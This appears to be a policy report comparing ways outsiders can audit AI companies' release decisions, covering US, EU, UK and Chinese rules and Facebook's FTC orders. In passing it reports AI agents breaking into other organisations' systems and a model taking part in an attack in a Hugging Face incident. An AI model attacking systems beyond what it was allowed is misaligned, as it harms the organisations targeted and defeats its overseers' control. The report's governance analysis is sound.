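On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the accord, which originally had none, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies.

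Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The deadlines make failure easier to see, since anyone can ask a company on January 1 who its auditor is, but they leave most of the important questions open. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no date for completing an audit, no clear penalty for missing a deadline, and no definition of the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor. Desai has complained that the accord also doesn't define "independent".

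The deadlines also come in an awkward order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for its controls, so the two may sign a contract before either knows which standards the audit will use. The company could then write standards that it already meets. A careful auditor would insist on a contract that let them criticise the standards as well as check compliance.

OpenAI and Anthropic might try to meet the first deadline by naming evaluators they already work with. It is unclear whether that would count as hiring an auditor, because the accord accepts either an "auditor or evaluator". METR's recent assessment of Anthropic's research was unpaid and did not cover all the company's controls.

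### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

The accord's fourth layer is a committee of directors, and two state regulators had already set terms for such a committee at OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Both attorneys general relied on commitments about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

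Under these terms, the committee belongs to the foundation, not the business. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can stop a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Zico Kolter, who heads the committee, described a weaker power when he spoke of requesting delays.

The terms also entitle the committee's head, who sits on the foundation's board but not on the business's, to attend the business's board meetings as an observer and receive the safety information that its directors get. This should make it harder for executives to tell the two boards different things.

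An observer would be less useful against a bypass that executives had kept from both boards. In the GPT-4 dispute, the directors had not heard about the India test from Altman, and an observer who receives the same information as the directors would miss the same things. A right to read the Safety Advisory Group's files, or to see a list of every launch, would be more useful for finding a skipped review.

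The observer is also part of OpenAI's own governance. The attorneys general secured a stronger internal check, but these rights don't provide for an outside auditor. Still, the case shows that a regulator can influence who may stop a release at a particular company without waiting for an AI law, much as the Federal Trade Commission used an order to reshape privacy reviews at Facebook. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI needed their consent to reorganise, so they couldn't easily do the same at a company that has never been a charity.

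### Arguments for and against compulsory audits

"No independent auditors verify their safety claims," Representative Lori Trahan said of the most powerful AI systems, as quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Trahan wants a federal law that would require the largest companies to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to outside audits. Under her proposal, regulators could update the requirements as the technology changes. This power would address a weakness of the Illinois Act, under which each company largely writes the rules that its auditor applies.

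State politicians add that they can't wait for Congress. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois Act, argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Pritzker told reporters at the signing that Congress and the president should pass a similar law but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. The case for acting early is stronger for audits than for most rules, because it takes years to train auditors and work out methods.

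The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also weakens the case for relying on reputation, since Arthur Andersen approved the accounts despite that risk.

#### Immature standards

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws, arguing that the state was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. This is a fair criticism of audits that judge how dangerous a model is. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but experts have not yet agreed on how to measure many of the risks. The federal government's main guide to managing AI risk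 is voluntary and under revision.

The criticism applies much less to checking whether a launch went through review, because an auditor can compare a list of launches with a list of approvals without any new science. Standards are also starting to appear. Desai points to a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. She adds that experts in models and experts in auditing can both contribute, but neither group is automatically able to assess every part of an AI system.

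The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one developer's policy blueprint depends on building a private market of assessors from nothing. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to do the assessments faster and more independently. Government assessors wouldn't need to please a client, but they would need expertise that AI companies pay very well for, and a government that wants its companies to win the AI race may not want to hear bad news about them.

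#### Cost

Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, so Desai's worry that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers largely does not apply there. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an audit that examines decision records would cost the smallest company the law covers at least 0.2% of its revenue, and the largest a much smaller share.

The cost of audits could still compromise auditors' independence. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on free computing credits from OpenAI, and according to the article on McNerney's site, the model that did the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Illinois bans auditors from having a "financial interest" in the company but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether free credits count.

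#### Box-ticking

A compulsory audit can become a formality that makes a company look safer than it is. Desai describes how a developer might hire an evaluator and agree with it on a narrow scope, and how customers might then mistake the favourable report for a broader endorsement. Under the Illinois Act, for example, an auditor might accurately report that a company had "substantially complied" without examining any model version that the framework exempted.

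This is probably the most serious objection to the Illinois Act as it stands, but it is more a reason to improve the audit than to abandon it. Illinois could require auditors to start from a complete list of launches and report how many skipped review. That would cost little and make it harder for a company to get a favourable report by having only a carefully chosen part of its business audited.

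#### Conflict with federal policy

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and warns of an emerging patchwork of state rules. The Illinois, California and New York laws share most of their definitions and thresholds, which makes the patchwork less of a problem. A company that prepares for an Illinois audit will already have most of the documents that the other two states require.

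Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Act, if the state finds that it meets several conditions. One condition is that it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act. The White House accord would seem not to meet this condition, since it doesn't require anything.

OpenAI has supported both of California's auditing laws and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The company gave up little by supporting the California laws, because neither requires it to be audited. A national law could be stricter than the Illinois Act or much weaker. If Congress overrode the state laws before 2028 without requiring audits itself, Illinois's audit requirement would end before any audits had been done under it.

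## European, British and Chinese rules that reach internal product decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires the largest online platforms in the European Union to hire an outside auditor every year, while the first audits under the Illinois Act are at least a year away. The DSA covers the risks that a platform poses to its users, including risks from any chatbot built into it. The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves and relies mainly on a regulator. Britain and China require companies to assess some products or research before going ahead.

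### What the AI Act lets outsiders see

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and document how they trained and tested each model. Most of this documentation goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, rather than to the public.

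The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply, contains many of the details. Its Safety and Security chapter requires a developer to send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to proceed. The report comes closer to a decision file than anything the Illinois Act requires a company to submit. But the company writes it and doesn't have to attach its review board's minutes or the objections the board overruled.

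Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model, but not to review the decision to release it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testing isn't required if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise the developer must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

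The chapter also explicitly covers models, not the AI systems that companies build with them. A new memory feature or a looser medical filter would matter under the Code only if it affected the risks of the model as a whole.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If this information isn't enough, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so.

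A developer can't set the terms of the European Commission's access as it can with an invited auditor. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would track the evaluators, so that the company doesn't learn what they suspect.

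The Commission chooses the experts and must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. If a model poses a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers mostly concern the model. Article 91 probably covers a review board's minutes where they bear on compliance, and Article 92 allows the Office to discuss internal testing and procedures with the company. Neither article mentions entering company offices or interviewing staff. The Office would therefore depend heavily on what the company sent, although the Commission can fine companies for incomplete or misleading information.

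### What the Office has done since August

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". It may use its formal powers when these discussions aren't enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received them, though the Commission didn't publish the full list.

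The Commission took a harder tone in September, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

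Virkkunen's list includes external evaluation, so the Office may now know more than the public about how these companies use outside testers. She didn't mention release approvals, and the companies' answers are confidential.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to Huxiu's commentary, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face incident as a prototype it never intended to release. But the Commission expects developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before launch. If the Act does exclude such prototypes, the Illinois Act reaches further on this point, because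 it covers a company's internal use of its models.

The Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The Digital Services Act's chain of duties

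The DSA applies more directly to ordinary product decisions. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each of these services must assess the risks it poses, including illegal content, harm to children and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. It must also assess risks before deploying any function likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The service must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

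These rules could cover the looser medical filter that the Illinois Act usually misses, because serious damage to people's health counts even if no single incident is catastrophic.

An independent auditor then checks every year whether the company has complied. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The fee can't depend on the result, and no firm can do the job for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential passages but must send the Commission the complete version with its reasons for the cuts, whereas Illinois officials may see only the redacted report.

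The duty to assess new functions before launch has already stopped one product. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. The programme rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok suspended it within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring it back to the EU.

### What the auditors have checked

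Auditors have been much more cautious than the Commission was with TikTok. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 audit reports and found that most auditors assessed only the procedural side of platforms' risk management. They checked, for example, whether the company had documented a process and linked each risk to a safeguard.

KPMG, Deloitte and EY, in their audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer policies on when a new function needs its own assessment. They didn't say whether any particular function should have had one, which would have meant deciding what counts as a "critical impact" without an agreed threshold. A company could decide that none of its launches was critical, and an auditor who checked only the written policy would have little to criticise. It would help if auditors asked for a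 list of every launch, with the company's reason for each one it didn't assess.

Companies generally do well in these audits. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. The companies may have improved, but KPMG is one of the auditors, and a high pass rate is weak evidence of how strict the audits were.

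Some auditors reject a client's reasoning. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

### Grok on X

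The Commission's investigation of Grok is the clearest test of whether the DSA can apply to a company's decision to add an AI feature. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which the social network X has offered since 2024. In late 2025 and early 2026, it produced sexualised images of real people, including children, when users asked it to alter photographs of them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

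On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a formal case against X. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment of Grok's critical functions before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The second question is about the release decision itself, and dated documents could largely answer it.

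Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir note that it treats these images mostly as something people make elsewhere.

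#### Why the yearly audit missed it

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, might have caught the omission if it had stayed. Its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) was unusually critical. Albert reports that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on how a platform managed its risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce the assessment. FTI also couldn't confirm that X had kept, or even created, the documents behind its risk assessments.

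X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing an investigation that the Commission had opened in December 2023. It then replaced this critical auditor with BDO, a member of an industry group whose published guidance was to avoid conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. Companies can have innocent reasons for changing auditors, but this change shows why it matters who appoints them.

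BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 24, 2024, to June 30, 2025, when Grok was already part of X. BDO gave no conclusion on whether X had properly assessed and reduced its risks, because those duties were under investigation and BDO couldn't get all the evidence it considered necessary. The European Commission had opened that investigation over other risks, before X added Grok's image tools, but it still kept BDO from judging whether X had assessed Grok at all.

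BDO gave a negative overall opinion, but said it would have been "positive with comments" if not for ten requirements it couldn't assess. For 14 other requirements, BDO assessed only the design of X's controls, not their operating effectiveness, because nothing had happened during the year that it could test.

The auditors' caution is understandable, because the Commission may hold evidence that they haven't seen, and an auditor whose opinion conflicts with the Commission's decision could face legal trouble. But an auditor could report which assessments exist, when the company wrote them and which products they cover. Such a report would have revealed the missing Grok assessment without requiring BDO to decide whether X had broken the law.

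By December 3, 2026, more than ten months after opening the Grok case, the Commission had not decided it. That day it announced preliminary findings in another case, about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for not properly assessing how likely and how severe the risk was. This is encouraging because it shows that the Commission will judge the quality of a risk assessment, not just whether one exists. However, the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach even preliminary findings. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

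### ChatGPT comes under the Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had brought an AI chatbot under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had reported around 159 million monthly users (Burges Salmon, *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*), above the 45 million threshold. The company has until January 2027 to comply.

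After that, OpenAI will have to assess any critical new function before deploying it in the EU, and an auditor will be entitled to relevant data. If the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed the function, the group's file could well count as relevant. The first platforms to come under these rules published their audits about 19 months after designation. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear in spring 2028, a few months after Illinois's audit requirement begins.

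OpenAI might still dispute which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission treats the product as a search engine, but a memory feature or a voice companion has little to do with search. Vergnolle warns that self-assessments achieve little if companies can choose which services to include. She wants the Commission to use the Grok case to settle what counts as a related system.

### Britain's inquiry into Snap's My AI

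The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has already examined Snap's risk assessment of My AI, a chatbot in the company's messaging app, Snapchat. Snap launched My AI for paying British subscribers in February 2023 and for everyone else that April. The chatbot used OpenAI's technology, and many of its users were aged 13 to 17.

British law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in ways likely to create a high risk to people. Snap had written one for its chatbot, My AI, so the dispute was about whether it was adequate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation in June 2023. In October, it provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of the new technology before launch, particularly to children. It warned that if it confirmed this finding, Snap might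 have to stop offering My AI in Britain until it completed an adequate assessment.

Snap revised its assessment the following month and showed the ICO what it had done to reduce the risks. In May 2024, the ICO announced that the new assessment complied with the law and closed the case without a fine or a final order. My AI remained available throughout. The ICO called the investigation a "warning shot" for the industry and said it would continue to monitor the product.

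The ICO's inquiry shows that an outsider can read a company's pre-launch assessment, judge its substance and get the company to improve it without first settling how to measure catastrophic risk. The ICO's main advantage was a credible threat to take the product off the market.

The case was also slow, ending 13 months after My AI became available to every British user, so any benefit to early users came late. The ICO examined only risks connected with personal data. An impact assessment might omit a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, and it wouldn't necessarily record who at Snap had approved the launch or whether anyone had objected.

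### Ofcom's powers over risk assessments

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can examine a wider range of harms under the Online Safety Act. Social networks, search engines and similar services must assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content harmful to children. They must update the assessment before making any significant change to the service, and keep a written record of it. Ofcom can demand that record and require a report from an outside expert at the company's expense.

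Ofcom applied these rules to an AI product on January 12, 2026, when it opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessments before making significant changes to its service. The European Commission asked much the same question two weeks later. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service.

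The Online Safety Act is less useful for chatbots that aren't part of a social network. Ofcom explained early in the investigation that the Act did not cover some chatbots, particularly those that neither search the internet nor let users share content with each other. If two companies released equally risky chatbots, the Act might therefore have required only one of them to assess the risks for Ofcom.

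### China's ethics committees

China regulates the internal review board itself. Under measures that took effect on December 1, 2023, organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up a science and technology ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. A committee needs at least seven members, including people with legal or ethical expertise and at least one person from outside the organisation. The organisation must register the committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up and report on its work by the end of March each year.

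For high-risk research, the committee's approval isn't enough. The organisation must also apply to a local or industry authority, which arranges a second review by at least five outside experts. Members of the organisation's own committee can't take part. The official list of high-risk work has seven categories, three of which concern AI:

- algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide opinion
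- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health
- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health

The committee must consider the experts' opinion in its decision and then check on the work at least every six months.

If China's rules applied to a Western-style AI review board, the board would have to tell the government it existed, report on its activities each year and send its riskiest proposals to outsiders before work on them began. These requirements would fill several gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' published frameworks. But Chinese officials can't necessarily use the rules to check every product release, because the rules apply to research and development. A routine filter change after launch, for example, may never reach the committee.

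High-risk work is exempt from the second review if it already needs government approval and that approval covers ethics. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. If the authorities accept this process in place of the second review, many of the best-known AI products could avoid review by outside experts.

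In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI. Under the draft, committees would examine matters such as fairness, human control and whether people can trace responsibility for a system's behaviour. Smaller organisations could send their reviews to specialised service centres. This would help companies with too few experts, but a centre that depends on their fees could face the same conflict of interest as a hired auditor.

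The annual reports go to the government, not the public. There is little public evidence of how often the outside experts reject an AI project or whether officials have punished a company for ignoring its committee. The 2023 measures mostly refer to penalties in other laws, so it is hard to say how much a large AI company risks by breaking them.

### How the rules compare

Only China's system sends some work to independent experts before that work begins. European and British law mostly requires the company to write its own assessment before a launch and lets outsiders examine it later. This causes less delay, but the product may harm people before a regulator discovers that the assessment is poor or missing.

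None of these rules expressly requires a company to give outsiders a complete list of its launches. The AI Office, Ofcom or a DSA auditor could probably ask for one, and should.

| Rules | Who may look? | At what? | When? | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office, experts the Commission appoints, and outside evaluators the company hires | Documentation, the Model Report and the model | Outside evaluation and a Model Report around launch; further checks whenever the Office asks | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
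| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission and an auditor the company hires | Risk assessments, supporting documents, data and premises | Company assessment before a critical new function; audit every year | Fines of up to 6% of global turnover |
| UK data protection law | The ICO | The impact assessment for a particular use of personal data | Company assessment before the use begins; the ICO can investigate later | An order to stop using the data; fines of up to 4% of global turnover or £17.5 million for defying it |
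| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom and outside experts | Records of risk assessments | Company assessment before a significant change; Ofcom can demand the record later | Fines of up to 10% of global revenue or £18 million; blocking through the courts |
| China's ethics review measures | The company's committee, the authorities and, for high-risk work, outside experts | Plans for research and development, and the committee's annual report | Before the work begins, with later checks | Mostly penalties under other laws |

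## Review boards in other fields that outsiders inspect

Chinese officials supervise companies' ethics committees, but the public learns little about what the officials find. Three older systems have left a better public record: the privacy reviews that an American regulator imposed on Facebook, the ethics boards that approve medical research in the United States, and the safety committees and resident inspectors of the nuclear industry. In each system, outsiders have a right to see how an organisation approved something risky, but they have still missed something important.

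### Facebook's first outside assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of offering privacy settings that did not stop outside app developers from getting users' information. Under a July 2012 order, Facebook had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years, and it hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

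PwC concluded in its 2017 assessment that Facebook's privacy controls had worked with "sufficient effectiveness" for the two years to February 2017. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, pointed out that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had by then harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data to help Ted Cruz's presidential campaign.

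The standard PwC used explains part of the failure. Its opinion covered the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", so Facebook's managers described their controls and PwC checked that description. If the managers left out a necessary control, PwC could still truthfully report that every control on the list was working. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that assessments under these orders were attestations, which rely on the company's assertions about itself. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also distinguishes an audit, which uses predefined criteria, from an assessment against a standard that the company set.

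PwC may also have done its audit without knowing about Cambridge Analytica. In April 2018 it was still unclear whether Facebook had told the firm, according to Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018).

The FTC had received a warning about a related problem. Facebook gave phone makers access to user data if they went through a certification process. In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC noted that Facebook had supplied little evidence of checking what the phone makers told it. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* argues that the FTC therefore can't claim it wasn't warned. But PwC included the warning as a caveat to a positive verdict, and later gave two more positive verdicts.

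### What the 2019 settlement requires before a launch

In 2019, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020 and lasts at least 20 years. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out a review process for any new or changed product, service or practice that uses people's information:

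1. Before the launch, the company reviews the privacy risks, the protections against them and what it tells users.
2. For each reviewed product that it goes on to launch, it records the protections and the result of the review, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection.
3. If the product poses a material risk, the company writes a fuller statement. Products for minors and products that use health data fall into this group. The statement must list any protections the company knew about but didn't adopt, with its reasons.
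4. Every quarter, the company sends the chief executive and an outside assessor all of these statements and a list of the decisions. The FTC can ask for a copy.

The second step should expose overrides, because a product that went ahead after a rejection would appear on the list as rejected. The third step would be just as useful in an AI company's decision file. For example, a team that decided against testing its medical filter in Spanish would have to write down why.

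The company still chooses the assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent directors must both approve the choice. Management can't remove the assessor unless a majority of that committee agrees, whereas X was free to replace the auditor that had criticised it. The assessor can't base any finding mainly on management's word, and must explain what evidence supports the findings and why it is sufficient. The company can withhold legally privileged material from the assessor, but the FTC can see any document the assessor has, including privileged ones.

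The directors' committee meets the assessor every quarter, with no managers in the room for part of the meeting. Shareholders can remove a committee member for doing this job in good faith only with two-thirds of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls more than half but less than two-thirds of the votes, so he can't do this alone. He must certify to the FTC each quarter that the programme complies.

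The order already covers some decisions about AI. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has to review the privacy risks of a chatbot that uses people's information, and of later changes to how it uses that information. The order does not require Meta to review whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

### What the assessor found

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering October 2020 to April 2021. Swift (2021) writes in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* that Protiviti's 230-page report found the foundations of an effective programme in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary", and concluded that "substantial additional work" was necessary. One problem was that Facebook had not fully established oversight independent of its product teams. *Completing a Six-Month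 Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), Facebook's own account of the report, described it as an objective view and a first step in a long process.

Protiviti was much more critical than PwC had been. The stricter terms probably helped, but they don't fully explain the difference. Protiviti was a different firm, was examining a programme only six months old, and had good reason to be careful after Cambridge Analytica.

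Outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses were, because Facebook and the FTC removed the details before releasing the report. A 2019 Supreme Court decision had made it hard for the FTC to reject a company's claims about what is confidential. More of the text came out in December 2021, but *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) judged it impossible to say whether Facebook was fully complying.

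### The attempt to pause Meta's launches

In May 2023, the FTC proposed to tighten the order again. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relied heavily on Protiviti's first report and argued that the number of gaps, and the severity of the worst ones, put the public at substantial risk. The findings on product reviews are blacked out in the public version, but the FTC presumably found fault with those reviews, since it wanted stricter rules for them.

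The FTC also accused Meta of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Meta had promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let some of them join group chats and video calls with other people. Most of this happened before the 2019 settlement. A review of documents can miss such errors, because a reviewer who read the product description would have approved the app as safe.

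The most drastic proposal would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied fully and had no material gaps. Neither the Illinois Act nor the Digital Services Act ties launches so tightly to an outside check. One material gap anywhere in the company would have held up every launch, including safety improvements, so the assessor would have been under great pressure not to call any gap material. Holding up only the launches that a gap affects would be more sensible.

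Meta objected at once, saying in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it would have spent more than $5 billion on the programme by the end of that year. In its formal reply, Meta (2024) argued that gaps were normal in a new programme, that it had since fixed them, and that the FTC had not identified any harm to users. It added that the FTC had acted hours before FTC staff were due to hear about Protiviti's next, more favourable assessment.

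Meta argued that most of the gaps were in processes it had imposed on itself. For example, the order required privacy training for employees, but Meta had also included interns and contractors, and Protiviti measured completion across all of them. If Meta is right, it would have had a cleaner report had it promised less. AI companies will also be tempted to promise less under the Illinois Act. An auditor can reduce that temptation by reporting breaches of outside requirements separately from failures to meet a company's more ambitious goals.

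Meta also submitted a report by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor, who wrote that the number of gaps is a poor measure of whether a programme works. He is surely right, since 20 untrained interns matter less than one unreviewed product for children. But because of the redactions, the public can see little besides the number of gaps. The FTC's lawyers answered in *Complaint Counsel’s Reply to Legal Issues* (2024) that Meta had missed some of the order's minimum requirements by the deadline, and that any later compliance came only after the threat of action.

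The case then became a dispute over whether the FTC could reopen the order. In January 2025 the commissioners rejected several of Meta's arguments, and Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with the decision but not with all of its reasoning. That May an appeals court allowed Meta to continue its own challenge, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. The two sides were still in court nearly a year later (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). By then almost three years had passed since the FTC proposed the pause, and Meta had kept launching products.

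### Reviews by machine

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Previously, human reviewers generally had to approve a change. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones.

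The order doesn't explicitly require a person to conduct the review, so automation doesn't obviously violate it. Automation could also produce more consistent records. But a product team that writes its own answers can leave out a risk that a human reviewer's follow-up question might have exposed. An assessor would need to check whether teams answer honestly, and have people repeat a sample of the automated reviews. AI companies will probably want to automate their own release reviews for the same reasons. If they do, an auditor should test the reviewing system as one of the controls.

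### What an AI company could copy from Facebook's order

Most of this process could transfer to an AI company. The order requires a written review of every relevant change at a company that changes its products constantly, so frequent launches are not a good excuse for having no records. The order also avoids the problem of safety thresholds, because the company has to record the risks, the protections and the alternatives it rejected, without the FTC having to define how much privacy risk is too much.

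The quarterly list includes only reviews, so it would leave out a product that launched without one. The assessor's full reports, which each cover two years, are also too infrequent for AI.

The FTC's power over Facebook came from the company's earlier violations, not from a licence the FTC could withdraw. The agency can't impose a similar order on an AI company merely because the company's product is risky. An AI company could voluntarily agree to the same terms, including protection for the assessor and the directors, but it would have to do so before a scandal led to a settlement.

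### Ethics boards in medical research

American researchers who want to test a drug or medical device on people generally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that assesses the risks to participants. Unlike most AI review boards, these boards must meet legal requirements for their membership. Each must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution.

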